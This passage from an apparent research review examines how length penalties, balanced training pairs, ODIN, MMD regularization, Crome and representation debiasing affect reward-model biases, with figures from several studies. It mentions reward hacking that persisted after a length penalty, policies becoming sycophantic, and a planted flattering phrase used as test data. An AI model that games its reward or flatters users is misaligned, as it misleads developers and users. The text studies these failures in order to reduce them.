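Accuracy on MMLU didn't change, and any change in sycophancy wasn't statistically significant. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution. Their explanation is that a penalty on words discourages hedging, which matches the third row of the invented table.

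The loss of accuracy is much larger than the gain in confidence, and the gain may not have caused the loss. A policy under pressure to be brief may skip the reasoning that would have led to the right answer, which would hurt accuracy more on open-ended questions than on a multiple-choice exam. That would be closer to overcorrection than to substitution. The classification can't distinguish the two explanations, because it counts any change in confidence together with a fall in quality as substitution.

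The run also provides little evidence about the features that matter most to the proxy explanation, because its main results cover length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy, but not detail, list items or structure. The strongest penalty may have cancelled the reward for detail. It subtracts 0.08 points per token, and in Wang's rewriting test invented details raised the same reward model's score by 2.52 points on average. At those rates, a detail that takes more than about 32 tokens loses more points than it gains.

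Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writers of these posts to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. This is further evidence that length is tied to unwanted features, and the covariance formula predicts from it that a length penalty would make a policy more sycophantic. The training run didn't show this effect, though it used a different model and different prompts.

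Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Miao's group, in which some reward hacking (scoring highly without doing what the developer wanted) remained after a length penalty. This is weaker evidence for substitution, because the remaining behaviour could have been there before the penalty.

### How balancing differs from a penalty

In theory, balancing the training pairs by length teaches a reward model a length penalty, much like one applied directly to its scores. At each length gap where the longer response wins more often, balancing randomly deletes some of the pairs it won. If it deletes half of them, the odds that the longer response wins also halve, whatever the two responses contain. A reward model that fitted the remaining pairs perfectly would give the same scores as one that fitted the full set, except that the longer response would score $\ln 2 = 0.69$ points lower at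 that gap.

The 100 balanced pairs from the proxy explanation show what happens to list items. Suppose they came from 130 pairs, of which the longer response won 80, and balancing deleted 30 of those 80 at random. These are the best-fitting weights before and after:

| Training pairs | Weight on more items | Weight on more length |
|---|---|---|
| 130 unbalanced pairs | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 100 balanced pairs | 0.90 | −0.49 |

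The credit for items does not change. Lamparth and colleagues prove a similar result for repairs that estimate a length term and subtract it. On the data used for the estimate, these repairs leave the reward model's measured reliance on every other feature unchanged.

A perfectly trained model doesn't shift its reliance from length to items when a developer balances the pairs. In practice, a penalty on the scores applies in full from the first step, while a reward model trained on balanced pairs has to learn the penalty that balancing implies, and training may stop before it does.

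*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) reported that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. This is a closer parallel to a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs than the GRPO run is, because the classifier itself comes to rely on another cue. Nobody seems to have measured whether a reward model gives more weight to detail or structure after length balancing.

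### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced ODIN, the two-output reward model that Zhao's and Bu's groups used for comparison. ODIN targets length alone, but it goes further than subtracting credit for length, because it pushes the correlation between score and length towards zero, whichever features produce it. In principle, it could therefore offset the credit that longer responses receive for detail or items without the developer having to name those features.

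The reward model has two final layers that share everything below them. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The model learns to rank the pairs using the sum of the two, with this extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch. Minimizing the term makes the quality score uncorrelated with length and the length score correlated with it. Another term keeps the weights of the two layers orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

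Chen and colleagues trained this model on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, starting from Vicuna-7B. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for the ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the repaired one, while accuracy slipped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. By that measure, the preference for length had gone. The accuracies on the two kinds of pair look different:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when the rejected response is longer | Prefers the longer response |
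|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | about 78% |
| Length term only | 83.3% | 44.8% | about 74% |
| Length term and right angles | 82.4% | 45.4% | about 73% |

The last column follows from the other two, since the chosen response was longer in 66% of the test pairs. The repaired model still preferred the longer response more often than the annotators did, and it misranked most pairs in which the shorter response was better.

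This is probably because two responses to the same prompt are never compared when the correlation in the loss is calculated. Chen and colleagues compute it over a batch of chosen responses and a batch of rejected ones, each drawn from many prompts. A model can therefore satisfy that term and still favour the longer response within a prompt, as the made-up model with a pooled correlation of 0 does. The results also vary between datasets. In Bu's test on WebGPT, ODIN favoured the longer response less often than the annotators did.

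Chen and colleagues compared the policies' win rates at each response length, so that a policy couldn't score higher just by writing more. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with ODIN did better than ordinary ones at average lengths of 210 tokens and above, and they also beat policies trained with a length penalty. Eight college students who compared responses of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

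The policies trained with ODIN showed no sign of the accuracy loss seen in the GRPO run. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, they scored about 34.6%, compared with 33.7% to 33.9% for ordinary policies with responses of the same length and 32.7% for the starting model. However, their responses averaged 230 to 260 tokens, while the starting model's averaged 220, so training hadn't forced them to be briefer. Chen and colleagues also didn't report how confident the responses sounded.

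### Repairs that reach beyond length

Three later methods address unwanted features in general. *Beyond Reward Hacking* makes the scores statistically independent of a chosen feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which adds rewritten responses to the training pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the unwanted feature from each response and trains the reward model on the resulting version.

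| Repair | What the developer must name | Measured effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Length | Rank correlation close to zero, but the longer response still preferred in about 73% of pairs |
| *Beyond Reward Hacking* | The unwanted feature | Stronger settings rank shorter responses higher, shown only in a plot |
| Crome, from Srivastava and colleagues | The features that make a response good | None in the main results |
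| Ng and colleagues | The unwanted feature, or (in theory) nothing if annotators differ enough | Not tested |

None of the three experiments suppressed length and another unwanted feature in the same reward model and then measured both. The prediction that suppressing several features reduces length bias more than suppressing length alone is therefore untested, and the evidence is about whether these methods are likely to help.

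#### Independence from a named feature

The regularization in *Beyond Reward Hacking* sorts responses into bins by length and adds a penalty for differences between bins:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty is zero only if responses of every length have the same distribution of scores. Like bias fitting, this requirement is stricter than zero correlation. One version of the method compares all responses, and another compares chosen responses only with chosen responses and rejected only with rejected.

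The penalty has the same weakness as ODIN's, because each bin mixes responses to different prompts. According to the paper, independence is also necessary but does not guarantee that a reward model would give a response the same score if only its length changed.

The researchers tested length on the Alpaca dataset with Llama-3 8B. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt and computed the average length at each rank. As the penalty grew, shorter responses moved up the ranking. Comparisons within a prompt are the ones that matter for a policy, but without figures it's hard to say how much of the preference for length remained.

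To test sycophancy, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the chosen responses in a set of training pairs. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the version that compares all responses and to 19.8% with the version that separates chosen from rejected. A planted phrase is much easier to remove than length, because a response loses nothing useful without it.

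Removing too much can reduce accuracy, as tests on film reviews show. The policies had to classify each review as positive or negative, and the training reviews linked positive sentiment to one topic, such as music or comedy. The version that separates chosen from rejected responses reduced the bias towards the topic, but accuracy was 9 to 21 points lower than with the ordinary reward model. On restaurant reviews, the same version greatly improved accuracy.

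One experiment did cover several features at once. The researchers sorted prompts and responses into 60 bins by demographic terms and measured how much a policy's decisions depended on gender, race and age. A lower coefficient means less discrimination. These are the results for prompts that only imply the person's demographic group:

| Reward model | Gender | Race | Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
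| Ordinary | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.224 |
| All responses compared | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| Chosen and rejected separate | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.158 |

The average fell for both versions, but with the second version the gender coefficient rose by almost half. The table has no error bars, so this could be noise, but it could also mean that some of the pressure moved to gender even though the repair covered it. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a repair for several features can still fail in this way, and that even a good result on the policy's own responses covers only the features the researchers measured.

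#### Rewritten responses and unrelated questions

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, works without a list of unwanted features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five features that make a response good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. Gemini then rewrites responses to make one of these features better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the better version in each new pair is labelled as preferred. Other new pairs match two responses with a question unrelated to both and are labelled as ties, to teach the reward model to ignore differences in style when neither response answers the question.

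The researchers started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and added only those new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence. This brought the dataset to about 3.5 times its original size. The table compares reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that score each response separately. RRM is the shuffling method from Liu's group, and reWordBench tests whether a reward model still ranks responses correctly after edits that shouldn't matter, such as extra quotation marks, typos or paraphrasing.

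| Reward model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome did slightly worse on pairs like those it was trained on and better everywhere else, as expected of a model that relies less on shortcuts in its training data. But its lead over RRM on RewardBench came from safety and reasoning prompts. On chat prompts, where a preference for length is probably most harmful, it was less accurate than RRM, by 0.9 points on the ordinary prompts and 3.3 points on the hard ones.

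The new pairs could even strengthen a preference for length, because a rewrite that makes a response clearer or more complete often makes it longer, and that rewrite is always labelled as better. Srivastava and colleagues use the ties to counter this. Each tie places the same two responses under an unrelated question with equal labels, so the model learns not to reward extra length there. However, like the proof by Liu's group, the ties don't rule out a length bonus that applies only to on-topic responses.

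Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. When each model chose from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with the rest ties. This tests the reward models on responses from a policy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. But without knowing the length or confidence of the selected responses, we can't tell whether Crome replaced one unwanted feature with another.

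#### Removing the feature from the representation

Ng and colleagues try to separate the information in a response that depends on the unwanted feature from the information that doesn't. A neural network compresses each response into a short list of numbers, reconstructs the text from it, and keeps one section of the list independent of the feature. The reward model takes only that section as input. Ng and colleagues prove that this separation is possible in principle if the feature varies enough in the data.

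A second theorem covers the case where the unwanted feature is unknown. It assumes that there are several annotators, that they all care about the features that matter, and that no unwanted feature influences all of them. A bias that every annotator shares would look the same as a real preference. A preference for length could be such a bias, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seemed to favour longer answers for their length. Ng and colleagues didn't test this version of the method.

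They tested the first version on sycophancy and on shoe reviews in which colour went with positive reviews and size with negative ones. For each method they varied how far the test data departed from the pattern in training and recorded the worst accuracy:

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Regularization from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | 0.54 | 0.34 |
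| Ng and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The new method was the only one to beat random scores on both tests. But all the reward models were small networks built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.63 still means that 37 to 40% of judgments were wrong.

Length would be a harder case than either of these. The method treats any information that depends on the named feature as unwanted, so if a developer named length, the network would also have to discard detail and the number of items wherever they rise with length. That would remove the correlated proxies without anyone having to list them, as the proxy explanation requires. But along with the padding, it would also remove useful information, such as the sixth symptom in a list of six.
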